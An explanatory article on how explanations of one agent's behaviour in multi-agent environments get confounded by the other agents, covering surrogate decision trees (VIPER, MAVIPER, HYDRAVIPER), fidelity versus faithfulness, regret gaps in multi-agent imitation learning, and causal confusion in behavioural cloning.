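# Confounded explanations of agent behaviour in multi-agent environments

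## What an explanation of one agent among many claims

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that drives a car, a bidding algorithm, or a language model that writes and runs code. Many agents work among other agents, and much of what each one does is a response to the others. An explanation of an agent's behaviour is confounded when it attributes to a fixed habit what is partly or wholly a response to the other agents present. This mistake matters most to people who study an agent in one setting and want to predict what it will do in another, with different agents around it.

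No established literature seems to treat the problem under this name. Parts of it appear in research on imitation learning, explanations of agents that learned together, causal models of games, and the economics of peer effects among classmates and neighbours. These fields use different words for similar things.

### Agents, policies and training

An agent's environment is whatever it observes and acts upon. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a policy as a sequence of decision rules that determine the action from the history of what the agent has perceived and done. A policy may be very short, like a thermostat's, or take billions of numbers to write down, as a neural network's can.

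Where several agents share an environment, each has its own policy, and the whole collection is the joint policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a product,

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h) × π₂(a₂ | h) × … × πₙ(aₙ | h),

where h is the history so far and a is the combination of everyone's actions. The formula assumes that the agents decide independently once the history is given. What happens next depends on the whole combination, so a record of one agent's behaviour is never a record of that agent's policy alone. The others' actions helped decide which situations it ever faced.

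Many such policies come from reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make rewarding actions more likely. A single learner usually practises in an environment whose rules stay fixed. When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, so that environment keeps changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) specifies that the other agents can correctly be counted as part of the environment while their policies are fixed, but not during a training run in which all the agents' policies change at once. Policies co-adapt when they change in response to each other. For example, two robots that learn to hand over boxes together have co-adapted if one always offers from the left and the other always reaches left.

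### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

Nobody can read a large neural network like a rule book, so a common approach is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the agent's choices and read it as an explanation of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes training a decision tree, a rule list or a sparse linear model to reproduce the complex model's outputs. For example, a five-line decision tree that reproduces most of a driving network's braking decisions would be a surrogate.

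Fidelity is how often the surrogate's output matches the agent's action on a given set of situations. A tree that matches the network in 90 of 100 recorded situations has a fidelity of 90%. *ReShap* (2026), a method for making reinforcement-learning policies interpretable, also scores its surrogates by the percentage of states in which the two policies choose the same action. Agreement on a finite sample doesn't guarantee agreement on every possible input, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats as a separate and much stricter requirement.

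An explanation is faithful if the causes it names are the ones that produce the agent's actions. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants by postcode, and everyone in the rejected postcodes also has a low income. The explanation "rejected for low income" then fits every case on file but is unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that researchers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for overlapping things. For explanations that can simulate a model's output, it defines faithfulness as how close the approximation is, which is also what fidelity means. Separating the two terms is therefore a choice, and it has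 a practical drawback because researchers can count matching actions but cannot observe reasoning directly. They have to assess faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

There is some direct evidence that one model can predict another's answers without depending on the same parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions. It measured how well one model's confidence in its answers predicted another's, then deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time to see whether the same deletions affected both models. The median r², the share of variation in one model's scores that the other's account for, was 0.718 for the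 answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. So models often agreed on the answer while relying on different sentences. Part of the agreement arose because both models got the answer right, and when both answered correctly, r² was higher for the deletion effects than for the answers. The models were built independently and none was fitted to imitate another, so applying the result to a decision tree fitted to an agent is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Two systems can match because both depend on some third factor, and fitting one to the other's outputs does not rule that out.

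*Faithful to What?* (2025) found a related gap in regression tasks, where linear surrogates closely approximated a neural network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did.

### The crossing

For example, two automated cars, A and B, meet repeatedly at a crossing with a signal light. The light is on half the time. B enters the crossing with probability 0.9 when the light is on and 0.1 when it is off. A ignores the light, watches B, and brakes exactly when B enters.

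An analyst wants to explain A's behaviour but records only the light and A's braking. The best rule the analyst can draw from these data is "A brakes when the light is on".

| Light | B | Share of encounters | A | Rule based on the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | enters | 45% | brakes | brake |
| on | stays out | 5% | drives on | brake |
| off | enters | 5% | brakes | drive on |
| off | stays out | 45% | drives on | drive on |

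The rule matches A in 90% of encounters, compared with 50% for a rule that always gave the same answer, so it is a good surrogate by the usual standard. But it is wrong about A, because A would behave the same way if its view of the light were blocked.

The surrogate's 90% fidelity reflects how closely B follows the light. If B followed it more closely, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the surrogate's fidelity would rise to 99% without any change in A. An analyst could learn what A responds to only from the encounters in which B goes against the light, which are one in ten here. As B becomes more regular, those encounters become rarer and the wrong explanation's fidelity rises.

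The light does affect A's braking. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. In the account of Bareinboim and colleagues, it replaces whatever mechanism normally determines X and leaves every other mechanism in place. If someone switches the light on by hand, do(light = on), B will enter nine times in ten and A will brake nine times in ten. If they switch it off by hand, A will brake one time in ten. The whole effect runs through B, which makes B a mediator, a variable that carries the effect of one variable to another.

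Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, so the pill lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancies. The total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant. The direct effect, which does not pass through pregnancy, is a stable biological relationship that carries over from one population to another. People usually want something similar from an explanation of an agent. An intrinsic feature is a property of the agent's policy that stays the same when the other agents are replaced. "Brakes when another car enters" could be an intrinsic feature of A, but "brakes when the light is on" is not, because that pattern would fail if the other car ignored the light.

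### When the other agent is not a mediator

Strictly speaking, nothing in this story is a confounder. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It can make them correlate even if neither affects the other, and if one does affect the other, it can make the effect look larger or smaller than it is, or even reversed. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) loosely defines confounding as a non-causal association that someone may misread as a causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which age is the confounder. Physicians reserve the better of two treatments for the oldest fifth of their patients, who don't recover on either. If the better treatment would cure 40% of all patients and the worse one 20%, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for the better treatment and 25% for the worse.

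The crossing gains a confounder if a hidden traffic computer gives B priority half the time. When it does, it switches on the light and radios B, which enters with probability 0.9. Otherwise the light stays off and B enters with probability 0.1. B now ignores the light itself, and A behaves as before. Every number in the table stays the same, and so does the surrogate. But switching the light by hand no longer affects A, which brakes half the time either way. The computer is a common cause of the light and, through B, of A's braking.

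So the same records are consistent with the light changing A's braking rate by 80 percentage points and with it having no effect. Collecting more of them would not show which is true. A causal quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind could determine it, and records of the light, B and A do not identify the light's effect without a further assumption about what influences B. Switching the light by hand and observing whether A brakes would determine the effect.

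VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, compare several definitions and recommend one on which a confounder belongs to some smallest set of variables whose control removes the confounding. They consider only variables that the supposed cause does not affect, which excludes B when the light moves B. When the computer moves both the light and B, B is eligible, and holding it fixed is enough to block the misleading path from the light to A's braking. B then counts as a confounder on their definition, although the common cause is the computer.

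The distinction matters less for explaining A, because the light plays no part in A's policy in either case. With B held fixed, A's braking is the same whether the light is on or off. This zero difference is the light's direct effect if the light moves B, and its entire effect if the computer moves both. The two cases differ in what would happen if somebody rewired the light. If an explanation leaves B out, the reader cannot tell whether it describes A's policy or the effect of rewiring the light.

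### Reacting to actions and adapting to policies

In the crossing, A's policy never changes. A reacts to what B does, and the analyst mistakes the reaction for a habit. The reaction need not be immediate. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that agents choose simultaneously in most formulations of multi-agent reinforcement learning. They therefore cannot condition on each other's current actions, but they can still react to what the others did a step earlier.

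Adapting to a policy, by contrast, takes place over many encounters, usually in training, and changes the agent's own rule. An analyst can describe the finished rule perfectly, including how it responds to B, and still wrongly assume that the agent would have learned the same rule with any training partners. For example, A may brake for B only because the B it trained with never gave way. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that in joint training, the co-adapted policies generate the experience that the agents learn from. As a result, agents may fail to cooperate even with partners that came from the same algorithm and differ only in the random seed, the number that initializes the training run's random choices.

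Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, show the same thing in a small game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching on a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either "on means cat" or "on means dog" earns the full 10 points if both players follow it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", which worked with a copy of itself but worked badly with other models; in one failed episode GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. When models wrote programs for both roles at once, the two halves of each program did better together (self-play) than halves from independently written programs did (cross-play). Anyone who watched Gemini play only with itself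 and reported that it "signals reliably" would have attributed a property of the pair to one agent.

These models did not train together on the game. Hayler and colleagues treat writing one such program as the counterpart of one self-play training run, and applying the result to co-adapted agents depends on that analogy. Poor cross-play scores show that success with one partner is weak evidence about the agent alone, but they don't establish which features of a policy are due to its partner.

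The two mistakes need different remedies. Swapping B for another car after training can reveal a misread reaction, but it may not reveal how training partners shaped the policy, because the finished policy keeps responding as it did before. Language-model agents complicate this because a sentence in the prompt can lead them to make a new plan without any training. In Alice's role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but in about 5% when told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy of itself.

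### Is there anything behind the responses?

A sceptic can object that a policy is just a set of responses, and that there is nothing more to what an agent is "really" like. Garrido-Merchán describes a deterministic policy as "a complete contingent plan", a list of what to do in every situation. The sceptic can argue that once this list is complete, there is nothing further about the agent for an explanation to get right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests of faithfulness rest on a similar assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

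The objection is largely right about policies, and the problem survives it. The surrogate at the crossing is not A's list of responses. What the analyst fitted was

P(brake | light) = Σ_b P(brake | light, b) × P(b | light),

where b runs over the two things B can do. The first factor on the right is A's policy. The second is B's behaviour given the light. With the light on, the sum is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the 0.9 comes entirely from B. The mistake is to read a blend of two agents' behaviour as the policy of one of them, and describing it takes no appeal to A's inner nature.

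The objection is stronger against the other complaint. If a policy is only its responses, then a finished policy belongs wholly to the agent that has it, regardless of how it was trained, and it makes little sense to call some of it borrowed from training partners. We can still ask which responses the same training procedure would have produced with different partners. That question has an answer whether or not a policy is more than its responses, and developers need the answer whenever they retrain an agent with new partners.

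The objection also clarifies what "intrinsic" can mean. Braking for B is a response to another agent, but it can still be intrinsic if it persists when B is replaced. This persistence is a matter of degree, since A might brake for every car but fail to notice a bicycle. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful interpretations will ever exist, and suggest asking instead in which regions of the input space an interpretation is faithful enough to use. A natural inference from their suggestion is that a claim that some feature of an agent is intrinsic should state the range of other agents for which it holds.

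## How surrogate models are extracted and what they do with the other agents

The analyst at the crossing had only a record of the light and of A's braking. Researchers who build surrogates for neural networks usually have the network itself, so they can compute its action in any situation. They still have to choose the situations on which to fit the surrogate, including how any other agents behave in them.

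### From a network to a tree

VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, turns a trained network (the "expert") into a small decision tree. It works in rounds:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the situations it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the expert acts.
2. Look up the expert's action in each of those situations, and add the pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
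3. Draw a new sample from this pool, favouring situations in which a bad action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to situations that the expert would never have reached. VIPER takes this idea from DAgger, an earlier imitation-learning algorithm.

The weight in step 3 is

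w(s) = V\*(s) − min_a Q\*(s, a),

where V\*(s) is the total reward to expect from situation s if the expert carries on, and Q\*(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and the expert carries on from there. The difference is what the worst possible action would cost.

This weight can improve a surrogate's performance while making it a less accurate description of the expert. Suppose that A loses 100 points for hitting B and 1 point for braking needlessly, and that the tree can use only the light. Situations in which B enters then get a weight of 100, and the others get 1. With the light off, B enters in 5% of all encounters and stays out in 45%, so the weighted totals are 5 and 0.45. Braking is therefore the correct action in about 92% of the resampled cases with the light off, and in nearly all of those with the light on, so the best tree always brakes. It avoids every collision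 but matches A in only half of the encounters, whereas the rule based on the light matched A in 90%. A tree that could use B's position would find A's real rule with or without the weights.

### What happens to the other agents

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to several agents with two algorithms, IVIPER and MAVIPER. Its experts come from MADDPG, a training method in which each agent's policy network uses only that agent's observation, while a critic network estimates Q from all agents' observations and actions.

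IVIPER builds one tree at a time. While it builds the tree for agent i, all the other agents keep using their expert networks, and the weight is

w_i(x) = V_i\*(x) − min over a_i of Q_i\*(x, a_i, a_−i),

where x combines all the agents' observations and a_−i stands for the actions that the other experts choose in x. Milani and colleagues describe this as treating the other experts as part of the environment, which is legitimate here because the experts' policies no longer change. They recommend it when only one agent needs a readable policy, or when the agents don't need to coordinate.

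MAVIPER builds all the trees together. Every agent acts through its current tree while the algorithm collects data, and the weight becomes

w_i(x) = E over a_−i of [ Q_i\*(x, π_i\*(x), a_−i) − min over a_i of Q_i\*(x, a_i, a_−i) ],

where π_i\*(x) is the expert's action for agent i. The average runs over all the joint actions the others could take, instead of the one their experts would take. (When teams compete, it runs over the actions of agents outside the team.) The trees then grow in turn, one level at a time. Before each split, MAVIPER predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded situation, and it discards the situations in which too few of the trees would match their experts.

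This filter makes sense for a team of trees that must work together, but it is a strange choice for explaining a single network, because it discards observations of that network when the trees for other agents perform badly.

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, which fits the trees separately but gives all members of a team the same resampled data. It weights the data by comparing the experts' joint action with the worst joint action the team could take, using the average of the team members' Q-values.

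| Method | How the others act while data are collected | Others' actions in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | no other agents | none |
| IVIPER | expert networks | the experts' choices |
| MAVIPER | current trees | an average over possible actions |
| HYDRAVIPER | current trees | teammates' worst joint action; the experts' choices for opponents |

For large teams, HYDRAVIPER also splits the agents into clusters, assuming that distant agents rarely influence each other. Splitting seven traffic junctions into two clusters reduced the largest set of joint actions to compare from 1,944 to 72. This reduction depends on someone deciding in advance which agents influence each other.

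The sampling and the weights would not affect the result if the tree could match the expert everywhere and the data contained every situation. But a small tree has to make errors somewhere, and the sampling and the weights determine where. Chen and colleagues found that trees of depth two and three did worse than trees of depth four in a task where three agents spread out over three targets. They explain that the best policy depends on both the other agents and the targets, and such shallow trees cannot account for both. So an explanation can leave out the other agents even when the data include their positions, because the tree is too small to use them.

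Milani and colleagues also suggest giving trees a simpler set of features than the experts had. That could make the trees easier to read and learn, but leaving out information about the other agents recreates the mistake at the crossing.

### Two accounts of the same defenders

The 2022 experiments used three simulated tasks in which agents move around a two-dimensional plane. In physical deception, two defenders guard two targets from an adversary that doesn't know which target is real. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey. The trees had a maximum depth of six, and Milani and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

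The main measure was a performance ratio, the team's score with trees divided by its score with experts. When one agent used a tree and all the others used expert networks, MAVIPER's ratio was above 0.75 in all three tasks with trees of depth six. IVIPER's was too, except for the adversary in physical deception. When a whole team used trees, MAVIPER's defenders did better than IVIPER's, and MAVIPER also clearly outperformed IVIPER in cooperative navigation. In predator-prey, MAVIPER had a significant advantage in only two of the settings.

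The largest difference appeared when the defenders faced a variety of opponents, drawn from all the tree-building methods and from MADDPG. IVIPER's defenders had an average success rate of 0.33, and the average for MAVIPER's was 0.44 higher. This is good evidence that MAVIPER's trees coped better with unfamiliar adversaries, but it doesn't show that they describe the expert networks better, because the test measured success rather than agreement with the networks. Performance ratios have the same limitation, and they can exceed 1.

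MAVIPER has not always outperformed IVIPER. In physical deception against a network adversary, Chen and colleagues found no substantial difference between them, with average rewards of 7.74 for MAVIPER and 6.94 for IVIPER and overlapping confidence intervals. When they applied the methods to simulated traffic lights in Cologne and Ingolstadt, MAVIPER did worst of the three. HYDRAVIPER's trees kept the average queue in Ingolstadt to 19.8, compared with 23.0 for the expert they were imitating. A tree that outperforms its expert must sometimes choose different actions, so good performance here is a reason to doubt that the tree describes the expert.

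The most telling result for explanation is that IVIPER and MAVIPER trees extracted from the same networks relied on different inputs. Milani and colleagues compared the feature importances of the defenders' trees in physical deception, at depth four and averaged over five runs. Both IVIPER trees relied mostly on the position of the real target, while the MAVIPER tree for defender 1 relied mainly on target 2 and the one for defender 2 on target 1.

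An analyst who read the trees as explanations would conclude from IVIPER's that each defender guards the real target, and from MAVIPER's that each defender has its own target. These accounts can't both be complete, and comparing the trees doesn't show which is closer to what the networks respond to. The analyst could find out by moving one target at a time in a network's observation and checking whether the network's action changes.

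The partners may explain part of the difference, since IVIPER's trees learned beside networks and MAVIPER's beside other trees. But the two methods also differ in their weights and in how they grow the trees, so the comparison can't isolate the partners' effect. When Milani and colleagues removed either the joint prediction or the new weights from MAVIPER, the defenders' performance fell, but this experiment didn't measure feature importance.

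Milani and colleagues write of their trees that "our goal is to deploy these policies, not the expert ones". A deployed tree is the policy, so reading it gives a faithful account of how it chooses. These criticisms apply only when someone reads the tree as an account of the network.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to distil an agent's policy into a decision tree, which is meant to replicate the policy faithfully, and then extracts a representation of the agent's behaviour from the tree. *ReShap* fits its surrogates to every state the trained policy visits, to keep them faithful to the behaviour the agent actually exhibits. That is a reasonable standard for one agent in a fixed environment, but when other agents are present, the states a policy visits depend partly on those agents.

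### What a perfect match leaves open

A surrogate might match its agent in every situation the agent ever visited. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related case, in which a mediator recommends an action to each of several agents. The paper's example is a route-planning app that learns from the recommendations of an earlier version. Some drivers always follow the app, while others leave the suggested route when they expect to gain by it.

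Write σ_E for the expert mediator and σ for the learner that imitates it. J_i(σ) is agent i's expected total reward when everyone obeys σ, and J_i(σ, φ_i) is its reward when agent i alone deviates according to some rule φ_i. The value gap is

max over i of [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ],

the most that any agent loses under the learner if everyone obeys. The regret of a mediator is the most that any agent could gain by deviating,

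R(σ) = max over i and φ_i of [ J_i(σ, φ_i) − J_i(σ) ],

and the regret gap is R(σ) − R(σ_E). A value gap of zero means that obedient drivers are at least as well off as before. A regret gap of zero means that drivers have no more reason to ignore the app than they had before.

Theorem 4.3 shows that a zero value gap does not guarantee a small regret gap. There is a game in which the learner reaches every situation exactly as often as the expert and makes the same recommendations there, so the value gap is zero for any rewards. But the regret gap grows in proportion to H, the number of steps in the game.

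The game in the proof has two players who share all rewards and choose among actions a₁, a₂ and a₃. Both mediators start by recommending a₁ to both players. If the players obey, they follow a path on which they earn nothing. If player 1 switches to a₂, they reach a state they would never reach by following either mediator.

In the side state, the expert recommends a₃ to both players. When player 2 plays a₃, player 1 cannot reach a reward, so deviating gains nothing and the expert's regret is zero. The learner has no data about this state and happens to recommend a₁ to both. If player 1 again plays a₂ while player 2 follows the recommendation, the pair enters a path that gives 1 point per step, for a total of H − 2. This total is both the learner's regret and the regret gap. In a 100-step game, a learner that imitated the expert perfectly in the states it had data for would still have a regret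 gap of 98.

The deviation would benefit both players because they share the reward. Regret measures the incentive to deviate from the recommendations, not the harm of deviating. The proof depends on the expert and the learner differing in a state that no amount of data from players who follow the recommendations would reveal.

With a single agent, the regret gap equals the value gap. A deviation is just another policy, so the best available policy earns the same amount J\* whichever mediator the agent starts from, and the regret gap is (J\* − J(σ)) − (J\* − J(σ_E)) = J(σ_E) − J(σ). With several agents, the two gaps can differ because the reward from deviating depends on what the mediator tells the other agents.

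Tang and colleagues offer two remedies, one of which is coverage, the requirement that the expert visit every state with at least some probability β. Ordinary imitation then has a regret gap of at most on the order of εuH/β, where ε is the imitation error and u bounds the loss from a single deviation. Because 1/β can be very large in long games, their algorithm MALICE gives more weight to demonstrations from states that agents would visit often if they deviated, which removes β from the bound.

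The other remedy is to query an expert. Their algorithm BLADES simulates deviations and asks the expert what it would recommend in the resulting states. (Expert queries can also cure causal confusion, an imitator's reliance on the wrong cues.) Both algorithms run through every possible deviation, and *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. It gives two algorithms for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, that also query an expert but avoid the exponential computation.

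### What carries over to surrogates

A surrogate for one agent isn't a mediator, and nobody has to follow its recommendations. But the mediator isn't essential. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) adapts the same game to agents with separate policies and reaches the same conclusion about how much a player could gain by changing only its own policy. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from fixed demonstrations, there is a two-player game in which this potential gain does not shrink even with infinite data.

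Regret is harder to apply to explanations. It measures whether agents have a reason to change what they do, and an explanation can be correct about an agent even if that agent's partners would gain by behaving differently. A low regret gap also doesn't establish that we know an agent's policy. Bergerault and colleagues show that if each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do, a small error on visited states is enough to keep the regret gap small. The imitators could still differ from the experts in every unvisited state.

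A simpler fact about data does carry over to explanations. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if two joint policies visit the same states with the same frequencies and take the same actions there, they agree in every visited state. The policies may still differ in states they never visit, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity can be wrong about any situation that never arose with the other agents the agent usually encounters. This is an inference from the theorem, but it needs no assumption about rewards, incentives or mediators.

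Unvisited situations matter only if new agents would bring them about. Freihaut and colleagues quantify this with a coefficient that compares how often states occur when one player deviates with how often they occur in the demonstrations. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), later work showed that a coefficient of this kind determines the amount of fixed data that imitation needs.

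The same reasoning gives a simple bound for surrogates. Let ε be the surrogate's error rate on the record, and let K be the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common when new agents replace the old ones. If the explained agent's policy stays the same, then

new error rate = Σ_s d_new(s) × err(s) ≤ K × Σ_s d_old(s) × err(s) = K × ε,

where d(s) is the frequency of situation s and err(s) is the chance that the surrogate is wrong in it.

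At the crossing, the rule based on the light was wrong in 10% of encounters. If a car that ignores the light and enters half the time replaces B, the two situations in which B goes against the light rise from 5% each to 25% each. K is then 5, and the bound on the error is 50%, which is also the actual error. If the original B had always followed the light, those situations would be missing from the record, K would be infinite, and even a fidelity of 100% would guarantee nothing about the rule's accuracy with the new car.

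Researchers who have the expert network can query it in any situation. VIPER and its successors query it only in situations that the current tree and the chosen partners produce. Running the network with a wider range of partners would cover many of the situations they miss. Someone who has only a log of another company's vehicle can't query its network, so they can't find out how it would act in situations the log doesn't include.

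### Predicting held-out cases and replacing the agent

Filling gaps is also harder when the surrogate replaces the agent, because the surrogate's actions help determine what every agent sees next. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tested this with language-model agents on a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of the others' positions relative to its own, then moves forward, stays or moves back. A run with 17 agents and 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model, so a surrogate that predicts the probabilities of the three actions with less compute would be useful.

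The agents read one of three descriptions: a short numerical summary, or one of two histograms with the same values but different labels. Ezaki and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate to GPT-5.4-mini's responses to each description, using training data mostly from artificial arrangements of agents, such as a single cluster at various angles. They then asked whether each surrogate could predict responses to artificial arrangements left out of training, whether the training data covered the arrangements that interacting agents produce, and whether the surrogate could replace the language model in new runs.

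All three surrogates passed the test on held-out artificial arrangements, but both histogram surrogates then failed on coverage. For one, none of the 36 test arrangements had adequate support in the training data, and in some cases the language model mostly stayed put although it had moved in similar training arrangements. For the other, only 5.3% of 1,430 arrangements had adequate support.

In the second failure, the language model's responses to the closest training examples disagreed too much with one another for 64.4% of the arrangements, even though every arrangement had an exact match in the training data. Ezaki and colleagues list several possible reasons, including missing descriptors, noise and changes to the model behind the service, but their analysis doesn't separate them. If missing descriptors are the cause, no surrogate that uses the same inputs could be faithful in those cases,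 however well fitted. The team stopped work on both histogram surrogates before trying them in new runs.

The surrogate for the numerical summary had better coverage, but it also had a fault that the held-out test had not revealed. On 30 arrangements taken from interacting populations, it gave staying put an average probability of 0.132, while the language model never stayed. The surrogate had correctly learned that the model stays when the others form two balanced, opposite groups, but it applied this to unbalanced arrangements as well. Ezaki and colleagues added a rule to distinguish balanced arrangements from the rest, which lowered the average to 0.033.

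They then froze the revised surrogate and compared its runs with 44 new runs of the language model. The new runs took 55,600 calls and used new settings for how far each action moved an agent. They scored both the actions and the final alignment of the group, because a surrogate can reproduce the overall pattern for the wrong reasons. Bergerault and colleagues give an example in which two pairs of policies visit three states equally often, yet player 2 gains an average of 2/3 of a point per step under one pair and loses an average of 1 point per step under the other.

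The revision reduced the average error by 0.057 for how often agents moved, 0.061 for the probability of staying, and 0.013 for final alignment, compared with the first version. The confidence intervals for all three improvements excluded zero, though some outcomes did not improve in some settings.

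## Causal confusion: when an imitator learns the wrong causes

A surrogate can fail because its training data leave out situations that arise later. It can also fail with plentiful data if several inputs predict the agent's action equally well but only some cause it. Researchers have studied this error most closely in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations. Fitting a surrogate to an agent's log is the same operation, although the surrogate is meant to explain the agent rather than perform its task.

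### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but the dashboard is blacked out in one network's images. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

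Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on correlates of the demonstrator's actions instead of their causes. A typical symptom is that the imitator performs worse when given more information.

To explain where the correlation comes from, de Haan and colleagues draw a causal graph. Let Xᵗ be the list of inputs at time t, and let Aᵗ be the expert's action. Some of the inputs affect Aᵗ, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous inputs and the previous action together form

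Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹],

which influences every input in Xᵗ. This makes Zᵗ a confounder. A pedestrian who stepped into the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which switched on the light. The same pedestrian is still in the road, so the driver is still braking. The light and the braking go together, although the light has no influence on the driver.

Once the imitator drives, Zᵗ reflects its own actions instead of the expert's. If the imitator hasn't braked, the light is off, so it doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

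### Why held-out data cannot reveal the error

Developers usually test a network on recordings held out from training. But these recordings show the same expert, so the light follows the driver's braking there too. Suppose the driver switches between braking and not braking in 2% of time steps. A rule that repeats the last action, as shown by the light, is then right 98% of the time on both the training and the held-out recordings. More recordings of this kind would make the 98% estimate more precise but would not reveal the problem.

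The imitator has learned P(A | X), how the expert acts when the inputs happen to be X. Because the imitator's own actions affect the inputs, it needs P(A | do(X)), how the expert would act if somebody set the inputs to X. For example, if a mechanic switched on the light by hand, the driver would keep driving. De Haan and colleagues prove that a model that correctly predicts the expert's action under every such intervention must have the right set of causes. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that variables in the data are independent only where the causal graph implies it.

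The experiments used MountainCar, in which a car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the imitator also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol printed on the screen. In the other, the number was random noise or the screen had no symbol. The imitators in both versions had the same network architecture and learned from the same demonstrations.

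All the imitators predicted held-out actions with almost no error. However, those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better than the others but played worse.

These tests show that a misleading input can do this kind of damage, but not how often such inputs occur naturally. For evidence of that, de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V and gave some of them a history of the car's past positions.

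| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The history improved the predictions but cut the distance driven by almost half and nearly doubled the collisions. The collision counts vary so much that they are weak evidence on their own. The overall pattern fits causal confusion, but Wang and colleagues did not give that explanation, and the scores don't show which inputs the networks relied on.

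Statistical tests on the log can fail to identify the causes. De Haan and colleagues tried this approach on MountainCar, where two of the three inputs were causes and the third was the previous action. They measured how many bits of information each input carried about the expert's next action. The causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654. Once Zᵗ was known, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so a standard test would classify none of the three as a cause.

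The test fails because the car's previous state and action exactly determine its current state, which therefore adds no information once those are known. This violates the faithfulness assumption. Much of what an agent observes changes just as predictably, so the problem isn't limited to MountainCar.

### Searching over subsets of inputs

The remedy in the 2019 paper is to train imitators for every possible set of causes and then find out by intervention which set is right. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, too many to train a separate network for each. A single network therefore covers them all:

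π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

Here G is a string of n ones and zeros, and X ⊙ G sets an input to zero wherever G has a zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero. During training, G changes at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs.

The search for the right G can use either of two kinds of intervention:

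- **Expert queries.** The imitator acts with randomly chosen subsets, and the algorithm picks out the situations in which the subsets disagree most about what to do. The expert says what it would do there, and each subset gets a score for how well it predicts the answers.
- **Policy execution.** The imitator acts with one subset for a whole episode, and the total reward is that subset's score. No expert is needed.

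In both cases a linear regression estimates one weight for each input, and the search favours subsets whose inputs have high weights. This reduces the problem from 2ⁿ scores to n weights. But a sum of separate weights can't represent two inputs that are useful only together.

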